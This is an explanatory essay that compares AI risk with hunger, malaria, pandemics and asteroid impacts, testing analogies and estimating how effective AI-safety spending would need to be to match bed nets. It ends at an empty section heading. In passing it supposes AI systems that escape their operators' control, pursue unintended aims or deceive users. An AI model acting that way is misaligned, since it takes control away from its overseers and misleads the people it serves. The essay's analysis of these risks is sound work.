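# Comparing AI risk with disease, hunger and other global problems

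## What these comparisons claim and how to test them

People often explain the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing them with familiar problems such as hunger, malaria, pandemics, climate change or nuclear war. Some comparisons are meant to raise concern about AI and others to reduce it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, likened worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

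Both remarks are short and leave listeners to supply most of the argument. The signatories grouped AI with dangers that governments already prepare for, while Ng grouped it with a danger so remote that preparing for it would be silly. A listener who accepts either comparison has more or less accepted its conclusion. Neither remark settles what must be true of a problem, besides its being global, for it to deserve attention today.

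### AI risk, extinction risk and existential risk

AI risk is the possibility of very large harm from AI systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. In misuse, a person uses a capable system to cause harm, such as by attacking a power grid. In an accident, a system fails at a job people relied on it to do. In loss of control, a system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Present harms are those already occurring, such as fraud with a cloned voice. David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* uses slightly different categories, listing damage to society separately from misuse and from the direct dangers of systems that act for themselves. These distinctions matter because a comparison can fit one kind of harm but not the others. A pathogen that leaks from a laboratory has something in common with a system that escapes its operators,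 but very little with voice-cloning software.

Extinction risk is the probability that a cause kills every human being. Existential risk also includes any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be among the worst events in history, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year but carries almost no risk of extinction. A person can therefore believe, without contradiction, that malaria does more harm today and that AI carries more extinction risk. Many arguments about priorities arise because one side is thinking of present harm and the other of extinction risk.

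The word "global" also has several meanings. Tooth decay is global because it occurs everywhere, a large nuclear war because it could harm everyone, and overfishing of the open ocean because no country can stop it alone. A problem can have any one of these properties without the others.

### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy uses a case that people understand (the source) to draw a conclusion about a case they understand less (the target). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the form in three steps: the source and the target are alike in certain known respects; the source has some further feature; therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *analogy bank for ai safety*, uses cigarettes as the source and AI as the target: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes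 do; governments regulate cigarettes; so governments should regulate AI.

Both premises of such an argument can be true and the conclusion false, and the support the premises give varies widely. It is strong when engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the two sets of equations match. It is much weaker in the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. Of the later logicians who considered Reid's argument, Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because its conclusion was so modest, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew almost nothing about the properties of planets that might matter. Arguments about future AI systems invite both reactions for the same reasons.

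Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "plausible", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. A speaker may use an analogy to argue that a conclusion is more probable, or only to show that an idea merits investigation. Darwin said he used the breeding of domestic animals in the second way, to introduce natural selection. Comparisons between AI and other dangers are often reasonable for this second purpose, but they mislead when someone takes them as claims about probability.

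The philosopher of science Mary Hesse (1966) laid analogies out as a table, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Reading across a row, one sees a similarity or a difference. Reading down the source column, one sees how the features of that case hang together, and above all which of them cause which. Three further terms sort the rows. People often credit them to Hesse, though the encyclopedia traces the vocabulary to John Maynard Keynes in 1921:

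- The positive analogy is the set of features that both cases are known to have.
- The negative analogy is the set of known differences.
- The neutral analogy is whatever holds in the source and may or may not hold in the target.

The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to argue about. The argument has a problem when a premise comes from it too. In the cigarette argument, nobody seriously disputes that cigarettes do more harm than good, but the claim that AI will do so is a conjecture, as the word "might" in the premise shows. The speaker has used a neutral feature as a positive one.

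Textbooks sometimes recommend judging an analogy by counting similarities and differences, but this is unreliable because an extra similarity can make the conclusion less likely. In 1993 McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely. But cold makes life less likely, so this extra similarity weakens the case for life on Mars.

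As a remedy, Hesse proposed two requirements. The shared features must be causally linked, in the source, to the feature the speaker wants to carry over, and the target must not lack any essential feature of the source. Critics think these requirements are too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed from them that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. It was a good guess, even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and that attraction. It is also hard to say which features are essential without knowing what the analogy is for.

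Paul Bartha, a philosopher who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, loosens Hesse's idea into two conditions (2010). First, the shared features must have a clear connection, in the source, to the further feature that the speaker projects onto the target. This connection may be causal, statistical, mathematical or legal. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, which means that no difference between the cases breaks it. Bartha calls a difference that does break it a critical disanalogy. Other differences don't undermine the analogy, however many there are. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) gives a compatible account from cognitive science, in which an analogy is a match between systems of relations and can hold between things that look nothing alike. So the fact that a virus is alive and a computer program is not isn't, by itself, a reason to reject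 a comparison between them.

A set of British court cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an illustration, shows how the two conditions work. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court reasoned that a manufacturer owes reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably hurt the consumer and the consumer has no chance to examine the product first. Later litigants tried to apply the principle to other accidents.

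| | Ginger beer (source) | Lift | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A snail in a bottled drink | A negligent repair, then a collapse | A defective machine |
| Could the injured person examine it first? | No | No | Yes, and he knew of the defects |
| Did the principle apply? | Yes | Yes (1941) | No (1932) |

The courts applied the soft drink ruling to the lift but not to the crane, even though the lift and the crane are both hoisting machines. The large difference between a drink and a lift did not matter because the reason for liability had nothing to do with drinks. The workman's opportunity to inspect the crane was a small difference, but it was decisive because the duty of care depended on people having no such opportunity.

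### Barnett's case against most AI analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the AI forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people who worry about AI should largely stop using comparisons to make their case. He collected ten from public discussion. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everybody loses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had suggested an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain once it is out. Others had spoken of aliens, octopuses and the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett objects that such comparisons give an audience the impression that the speaker has a worked-out model of how AI systems will behave, when the speaker has none.

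Barnett accepts three uses of analogies. The first two are explaining a new concept and giving someone a mental picture. Analogies may do both well, but used this way they prove nothing. The third is supplying a base rate. The speaker groups the new case with a set of past cases, its reference class, and asks how often a given outcome occurred among them. This is a real argument, but Barnett thinks it is weak until someone has searched for all the relevant past cases, whether or not they support the speaker's conclusion. A person who cites failed predictions of famine as grounds for doubting warnings about AI should also cite the warnings that came true.

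Most people do no such search. Barnett's sharpest charge is that they choose the source of a comparison for the feeling it produces. His main example comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, who on a podcast compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but can tear off its keeper's face when grown. Barnett asks why the comparison is with a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Either animal could show that a trained creature might turn on its trainer, but only the chimpanzee makes it sound likely. Human evolution produced people who do not pursue what evolution selected for, and Barnett has the same doubt about comparing AI training with it, because one could equally compare AI training with the learning a person does in a lifetime.

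Barnett wants arguments about AI systems themselves instead of analogies. These arguments, which he calls object-level, cover how developers train the systems, what evidence there is about their behaviour, and what would have to happen for them to do harm.

Several readers answered him in the comments. Chris Leong thought that giving up analogies would be a losing strategy because most people need something concrete. He proposed that a writer who offers one analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain where AI falls between the two. Under that rule, anyone who compares AI with a pandemic would also have to discuss the comparison with Mars.

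Barnett expected AI systems to be numerous, friendly, trained on human culture and increasingly subject to oversight, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of the trends of 2024. In his reply, Manheim questioned the word "straightforward". It suggests that continuing in a straight line is simpler or safer than expecting exponential or sudden change, and Barnett had given no argument for that. Manheim wrote that without an explicit model, such a forecast is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and worse than an open analogy because readers cannot see what to challenge. Another reader pointed out that Barnett's phrase about AIs being "born directly into our society" implicitly compares them to human children. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate his position, not to argue for it.

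Manheim is right that extrapolation has the form of an analogy. The forecaster takes a feature of the source (the systems of 2024 are mostly helpful) and carries it over to the target (much more capable systems), and the difference in capability might make the analogy fail. But present AI systems are a better source than chimpanzees, because researchers can test them and check whether the trend continues when new ones appear. Researchers would learn very little from more facts about chimpanzees.

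Barnett's demand for object-level evidence also has a limit. It clearly suits most of his ten examples, which are about what AI systems will be like. But a comparison with malaria or Mars is largely about how people should divide money and effort among dangers. Facts about AI training are relevant to that question, but answering it still requires comparing the dangers.

### What a comparison does to policy

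A comparison can change what governments do even if it is poor evidence. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) catalogues 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns each raises. It sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant). Officials who think of AI as a product turn to product-safety law, which may overlook risks that arise during development. Those who think of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons focus on arms races and proliferation.

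Maas's best evidence comes from older technology. For more than a decade the American military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. He argues that this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In American law, the choice of analogy may also determine who is liable for a chatbot's falsehoods. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend some of that protection to a chatbot's maker if it likens the chatbot to a search engine, but would not if it regards the chatbot as a producer of content.

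One of Maas's cases has the same structure as the crane. Researchers who argue over whether to publish AI work that criminals could misuse sometimes appeal to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair the software. But Maas notes that when an AI capability exploits a weakness in society, such as people's readiness to believe a forged video, the repair may be far more costly or may not exist. The reason for disclosing software flaws then doesn't apply to publishing the AI work.

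It is less certain how strongly wording changes opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which participants read about crime described as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" leaned further towards policing, and those who read "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, but a majority of both groups preferred law and order. More recently, Cheng and colleagues, whose work is summarised in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. The warmth and competence in people's metaphors predicted their trust in AI and their adoption of it, even after accounting for demographics. This is a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose more favourable metaphors. *Metaphors for AI* also found no academic study of the metaphors in the debate on AI safety and security,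 so nobody can quantify how the comparisons with pandemics and Mars have affected public opinion.

Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. He advises policymakers to ask which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, and what other metaphor they might have chosen. That tolerance suits figures of speech, but a comparison used in an argument can fail to support the conclusion, as the crane case shows.

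### Four questions for each comparison

Bartha's two conditions and the warnings from Barnett and Maas amount to four questions to ask about any comparison between AI and another problem.

1. What do the two cases share? The feature has to be established in both. If it is established for the disease and only conjectured for AI, the conjecture needs its own evidence.

2. What conclusion does the speaker draw? "AI deserves some research now", "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe" and "governments should license AI laboratories" are separate conclusions, and a comparison that supports the mildest of them may do nothing for the others.

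3. Does the conclusion depend on what the cases share? One has to look at the source alone and ask why the further feature holds there. If governments prepare for pandemics because pandemics have happened before, then the fact that AI could also cross borders is beside the point.

4. Which difference would overturn it? This will be a difference that removes the reason found under the third question. If the speaker cannot name any, the likely explanation is that nobody has yet worked out what that reason was.

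## Hunger and malaria: why being global does not settle what needs attention now

Hunger and malaria come into arguments about AI from two directions. Some people say that AI risk, like hunger and disease, threatens the whole world and so needs attention now. Others say that hungry and sick people exist today, whereas an AI catastrophe has no victims yet, so AI can wait. The first argument, written out, has four steps:

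1. Hunger and malaria are global problems.
2. Hunger and malaria deserve attention now.
3. AI risk is a global problem.
4. Therefore AI risk deserves attention now.

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true while step 4 is false. The Sun is growing brighter, and in roughly a billion years it will make the Earth too hot for people. That would affect every country and threaten everyone alive, and no country could deal with it alone. Yet it deserves almost no attention today, because work done this century would barely help and later generations will have hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Hunger and malaria must therefore deserve attention now for some reason other than being global.

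The second argument fails too, as work on malaria shows. A bed net protects a child who has not yet caught the disease, so its whole benefit lies in the future. Malaria researchers also prepare for dangers that have barely begun. Treatment relies mainly on drugs derived from artemisinin, and at least eight African countries have confirmed or suspected drug resistance, according to the World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), a summary of its annual malaria report. Drug developers have already developed the first combination treatment without artemisinin, before the existing medicines have failed across the continent.

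One could answer that malaria kills children every year, so next year's victims are close to certain. This is a better argument than the original, but it is a different one. It depends on how probable future victims are and how long a remedy takes to prepare, not on whether anyone has died yet.

### Three meanings of "global"

Hunger is global in the sense that it occurs nearly everywhere, though very unevenly. The latest UN estimate, in WHO's *UN report* (2026), is that 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, down from 8.6% in 2022. Down To Earth's *Global hunger falls in 2025 but world remains off track* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 608 to 696 million and the rates as 20% in Africa and 6% in Asia. Hunger on this scale does not threaten everyone, and a government can do a lot to reduce it in its own country, though events abroad still matter.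 The UN agencies expect 510 to 520 million hungry people in 2030, depending on how long the conflict in the Middle East keeps pushing up food prices.

Malaria is less widespread than hunger. It killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them children under five, and WHO reports that 95% of the deaths were in its African region. The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports that malaria is endemic in 80 countries, down from 108 in 2000. WHO has certified 47 countries as malaria-free, so countries can eliminate the disease one at a time, although insecticide-resistant mosquitoes do spread across borders.

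Unlike the harms of hunger and malaria, the very large harms that AI might cause have not happened anywhere. If AI systems escaped human control and became as dangerous as some researchers fear, they could harm everyone, and one country's caution would not protect it from systems built in another.

| | Hunger | Malaria | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it occur everywhere? | Nearly, but unevenly | No | No, the very large harms have not occurred |
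| Could it harm everyone? | Not at present levels | No | Yes, if the worst fears are right |
| Does it take many countries to solve it? | In part | In part | Probably |

Malaria fits none of the three meanings of "global" well, yet the case for spending money on it is among the strongest in philanthropy. The argument fails Bartha's first condition because nothing in the source case connects being global with deserving attention. Being able to harm everyone matters because it makes the worst outcome larger, but step 3 leaves out how likely that outcome is and whether anyone can do anything about it.

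### What makes a problem a priority

Whether a problem deserves attention now depends on how much harm it does (scale), how likely the harm is, when it would come, how much of it extra effort would remove (tractability), and how little effort it already receives for its size (neglectedness). A donor or government ultimately needs to know what the next dollar or hour of work would achieve, and these factors are mostly ways of estimating that.

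Work on some problems can do far more good than work on others. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, it estimates that the world's poorest people are about 20 times worse off than Americans on the poverty line, and that the most cost-effective ways of helping them can have over 100 times the impact of work on social issues in rich countries.

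80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruists often combine scale, tractability and neglectedness in a formula:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The first factor measures scale and the second measures tractability. The third measures neglectedness, because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger percentage than a large one.

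For malaria, one can fill in all three. One per cent of the deaths in 2024 is 6,100. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria that year, so 1% more would be $39 million. GiveWell is an American organisation that searches for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates that bed nets save a life for every $5,500, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. At that price, $39 million would save about 7,100 people, so 1% more money would prevent 1.2% of the deaths. A general rise in malaria spending would probably do less, because GiveWell looks for the places where nets do the most good.

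The formula has no separate factor for probability. This doesn't matter for malaria, because the deaths are already happening. For AI, the first factor has to be the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, and people who have studied that probability disagree enormously about it.

Hunger and malaria show that scale alone does not determine which problem needs attention now. More than twice as many people went hungry in 2025 as there were malaria cases in 2024, but GiveWell's four top programmes provide nets, preventive malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccination rather than food. They save lives at an estimated $3,500 to $5,500 each. War, extreme weather, debt and food prices cause much of the world's hunger, and a charity cannot change these as easily as it can deliver nets.

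Each additional dollar also does less good as funding grows. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces that the funder has raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The funder warns other donors that each further dollar will achieve less than before, and GiveWell has already lowered its cost-effectiveness standard for programmes. Malaria still has room for more money, since spending in 2024 was less than half of the $9.3 billion that the global malaria strategy called for in 2025.

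Because returns fall as a cause receives more money, a large funder can divide its money among causes so that the next dollar does about as much good in each. Coefficient Giving tries to do this among its health programmes while also rapidly expanding its work on AI. The prospect of advanced AI also gives it a reason to fund health work sooner. If advanced AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less health aid later, so health money may do more good now than in ten years.

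### How much AI spending would have to achieve

We can estimate how effective spending on AI would have to be to match spending on malaria by comparing expected lives saved, which is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in the chance of losing them. This estimate counts only people alive today and assumes that a charity can save a life for $5,000, a round figure within GiveWell's range.

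- $1 billion spent on malaria saves $1 billion ÷ $5,000 = 200,000 lives.
- An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8.2 billion people.
- If $1 billion spent on AI lowers the probability of that catastrophe by *d*, it saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives in expectation.
- The two are equal when *d* = 200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points.

The money would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 1 in 41,000, for example from 1% to 0.9976%.

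The threshold changes with the cost of saving a life, though not by much. At $3,500, GiveWell's estimate for vitamin A, it rises to about 0.0035 percentage points. In practice, $1 billion may save fewer than 200,000 people. Coefficient Giving's new $1 billion nearly doubles its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, which it believes saved over 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 per life saved, perhaps because some of the programmes mainly relieve illness. At that cost, the threshold falls to 0.0012 percentage points.

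The sum also leaves out benefits on both sides. A small child saved from malaria usually has more years ahead than the average person alive, which strengthens the case for nets. Work that makes extinction less likely might also prevent smaller AI disasters, which would strengthen the case for work on AI risk.

The reduction *d* is the total risk multiplied by the share of it that $1 billion would remove. If the risk is large, the money needs to remove only a small share of it to achieve a given *d*.

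| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% |
| Below 0.0024% | No share is large enough |

Nobody has measured either number, but researchers have measured the effect of bed nets on child deaths. In randomised trials in several African countries, they gave treated nets to some villages first and compared child deaths there with those in villages still waiting. Other health programmes have similar evidence. Coefficient Giving is paying for infants in Burkina Faso to receive the antibiotic azithromycin, which reduced child mortality by roughly 14% in a large randomised trial.

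No one can run such a trial on extinction, because there is only one world to test, and extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to record it. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as whether a new training method makes an AI system less likely to deceive its users in tests. Estimating how much such a result changes the probability of extinction takes a series of judgements, any of which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Donors can therefore use the sum to see how effective AI spending would have to be, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is that effective.

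### Matthews on tiny probabilities

In 2015 the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists at Google and came away worried that the movement was turning from global poverty to AI. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes the defence he commonly heard there, which was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk "trumps global poverty" because it might save 10^52 future people (a 1 followed by 52 zeros). That number comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumed that humanity might travel between solar systems and learn to run human minds on computers.

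Matthews objected that this reasoning could justify almost anything. Suppose a wizard claims that humanity will die out unless someone pays him $10 to cast a spell. He is almost certainly lying, but multiplying the tiny chance that he isn't by 10^52 lives makes paying him seem worthwhile. Bostrom calls this kind of case "Pascal's mugging".

Matthews also doubted that anyone could estimate the probabilities well enough. If a $1,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-17, it saves an expected 10^35 lives, but if it lowers the risk by 10^-66, it saves far less than one life. He saw no way to tell which risk reduction was closer to the truth.

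In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered that one can at least rule out a probability as low as 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to start a dangerous AI system. In that second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow him up, a presidential election ends in a tie, and he wins the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got about 10^-65. Anyone who takes 10^-66 seriously must therefore think this story ten times more likely than a donation making the difference. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* similarly argues that being deeply uncertain whether something will work is different from being nearly sure that it won't.

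Both replies are right about 10^-66, but they leave an enormous range of possible values. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* also goes too far in advising uncertain people to move their guesses towards 50%, since someone who knows nothing about a lottery should not give a ticket an even chance of winning.

The dispute narrows a great deal if we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today. At $5,000 per life saved, a $1,000 donation to malaria charities saves 0.2 lives. To match that, $1,000 spent on AI has to lower the risk of extinction by about 2.4 × 10^-11. Even the more favourable of Matthews's two figures, 10^-17, is over two million times too small. The wizard also fails this test. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, the expected number of lives saved is large only if the probability is reasonably large, so the comparison with malaria cannot become a Pascal's mugging.

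The same calculation shows how heavily the more ambitious arguments depend on counting future people. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert summarise a 2021 paper in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save far more lives, in expectation, than bed nets. If only today's population counts, that reduction is worth 82 lives, and malaria charities could save as many for about $410,000. About 20 trillion people would have to be at stake for the reduction to match the 200,000 lives that $1 billion can save. Someone who thinks the future holds that many people, and that they count as much as anyone living, can accept the argument. Others would need evidence of a much larger reduction in risk.

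In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews writes of "whiffing it in 2015" and says he now takes the startling predictions of people worried about AI much more seriously. One example he gives is former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews says the actual figure is on course to be $650–700 billion. A good record on investment is some reason to trust the same people about how fast AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, and no evidence about how much $1 billion would reduce the danger.

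### Thorstad on weak evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, spent three years at an Oxford institute connected to effective altruism and admires the movement's work on health and poverty. In his interview with Pierson and Gibert, he described its turn towards the far future as a move away from work with large effects and good evidence. He doubts that existential risk is very high, or that the projects donors fund to reduce it achieve much. He thinks some of these projects are worth doing, and he credits effective altruists with urging governments to prepare for pandemics before COVID-19. But a beneficial project isn't necessarily the best use of the money, and he says preventing malaria might be worth more if one doesn't count 10^30 or 10^40 future beings.

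One of the views he finds most speculative is the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and that if it survives, the risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then

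*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, that comes to four more centuries. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk, while changing nothing afterwards, raises the expected value by exactly *f* × *v*. So even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, because the later dangers remain. Anyone who claims that the gain is astronomical must also claim that later centuries will be much safer or worth vastly more than this one.

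This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on 10^52 future people, but it hardly affects the malaria calculation, which leaves out everyone born later. To refute that calculation on the size of the risk alone, Thorstad would have to show that the chance of extinction from AI is below about 1 in 41,000. Thinking that the risk is not very high is far from enough, because someone could also think that of a risk of one in a thousand. At that level, $1 billion would match the malaria spending if it removed 2.4% of the risk.

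Thorstad's doubts about the projects themselves weaken the case for AI research more. A donor might think $1 billion of AI research has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 percentage points and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The expected reduction is then 0.005 percentage points, about twice the threshold. If the donor's confidence drops from 10% to 2%, the expected reduction falls to 0.001 points, and the malaria charities become the better choice. The two options are equal at a confidence of about 5%, and a donor cannot tell from present evidence whether 10% or 2% is right. Thorstad also believes that some AI safety work has done net harm. A donor who agrees with him has to include possible harm in the estimate, which could make the expected reduction negative.

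Weak evidence does not make the benefit of AI work zero. Early work on any danger begins with weak evidence, so a donor who funds only what trials have tested will never fund a first attempt. But Thorstad is right that a guess about AI and a measured effect of bed nets should not get equal trust just because both can be written as lives per dollar.

### The claim of people suffering now

Many people object to putting AI first for moral reasons that have little to do with probability. *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015) quotes Matthews's complaint that the movement reflected its members' interests more than "a desire to help actual people". Deiseach, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, thought it wrong to ignore "real present suffering" for the sake of billions of people who may never be born, and gave feeding the hungry as an example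 of what donors would neglect.

This is a strong objection to arguments that depend on future people. It has less force against the malaria sum, because the 8.2 billion people in it are alive today, including the 645 million who are hungry and the children who sleep under the nets. Concern about AI doesn't require much interest in the distant future either. A commenter on *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is "not really a longtermist" (someone who gives special weight to the far future), but still considers it far more important to get people working on AI and biological risks, even with a focus on the near term.

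Bed nets work by shifting probabilities, as AI research does. At about $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved, charities hand out roughly 900 nets for each death they prevent, and nobody can identify the child who would have died. But donors to malaria charities get feedback, since researchers can compare death rates in places with and without nets. If no AI catastrophe happens, donors to AI research may never find out whether their money helped prevent one.

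People also differ in how they weigh long odds. Spending $1 billion on malaria saves about 200,000 people with reasonable confidence. At the threshold, the same money spent on AI has about 1 chance in 41,000 of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The expected number of lives saved is the same, but plenty of thoughtful people would choose the malaria charities, and expected value gives them no reason to reconsider unless they already accept it as the right way to choose. However, governments routinely pay to make very unlikely disasters less likely. Aviation regulators take some one-in-a-million risks seriously, and few people consider that wasteful when no plane crashes.

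Fairness is another reason to favour spending on malaria. The disease mostly kills young children in poor countries, who have had the least chance to enjoy life, while extinction would kill rich and poor people alike. If a donor counts saving a child from malaria as ten times more important than saving an average person, the threshold for $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk rises from 0.0024 to 0.024 percentage points. If the risk of extinction were 1%, the money would then have to remove 2.4% of that risk instead of 0.24%.

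## Overpopulation on Mars and an approaching asteroid: when to start on a future problem

Nobody knows when, or even whether, AI will become able to do very large harm, whereas malaria charities know when people will need their help. People disagree about how much to do about AI before they find out. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars has shaped that disagreement, as has the reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who used the comparison of an asteroid on course to hit the Earth.

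### What Ng said about Mars

Ng made the remark in February 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview about the fears of people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and pollution might be killing them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

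Ng thought evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, if it ever came, and he did not know how anyone could usefully work on something so distant. He also believed that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. If he was right about the algorithms, safety researchers in 2015 had nothing to test their ideas on.

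He repeated the comparison at a conference a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Each time he was more worried about people losing their jobs.

Either claim can be true without the other. A leak from buried nuclear waste might be a thousand years away, but engineers have to think about it now, while they are choosing the site. A supervolcano might erupt next year, but geologists have no way to stop it. Readers noticed the distinction at the time in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One commenter agreed with Ng that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively. Another wrote that supporters of early research denied that anyone could be confident of having enough time, but were not themselves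 confident that dangerous AI would come soon.

### Arrival date minus lead time

Russell developed that last point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). When to start on a problem, he argued, depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers detected a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. The rule behind his example is a subtraction:

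latest safe start = arrival date − lead time

The lead time is how long it takes to prepare a remedy. If engineers need 20 years to build something that can deflect the asteroid, they have to start by 2049, and if they need 50, they had to start in 2019, when Russell was writing. He expected an emergency project to begin at once because nobody could say how long the work would take.

The rule does not refute Ng if he is right about the date. When a danger is 300 years away and preparation takes 50, people can safely wait 250 years. Russell's asteroid is 50 years away, so his example assumes a much earlier arrival than Ng did. But the rule does show that "it won't happen soon" is not a sufficient reason to wait. People also need to know that preparation will take less time than they have left.

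Since AI has no known arrival date, the subtraction has to become a probability. Preparation comes too late if the danger arrives before the work is finished, so:

chance of being too late = chance that the danger arrives within (years of waiting + lead time)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparation takes ten years and that the danger has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 40% chance of arriving within fifteen.

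| | Work finishes in | Chance that the danger comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Start today | 10 years | 25% (one case in four) |
| Wait five years | 15 years | 40% (two cases in five) |

Work that starts today has a 25% chance of being too late, and waiting five years raises that chance to 40%. A forecaster with these estimates could believe that the danger probably won't arrive within fifteen years and still have a strong reason to start now.

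The strength of the case for starting now depends on what happens if the danger arrives before the work is finished. A large asteroid that nobody has deflected is certain to do terrible damage, but advanced AI might arrive before the safety work is done and still do no great harm. Suppose a five-year wait makes it 15 percentage points more likely that AI arrives first. If one such case in ten led to catastrophe, the wait would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Waiting also has benefits, since people may learn which work is worth doing. It makes sense to wait if the expected benefits outweigh the added risk.

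### The argument over "more than 25 years"

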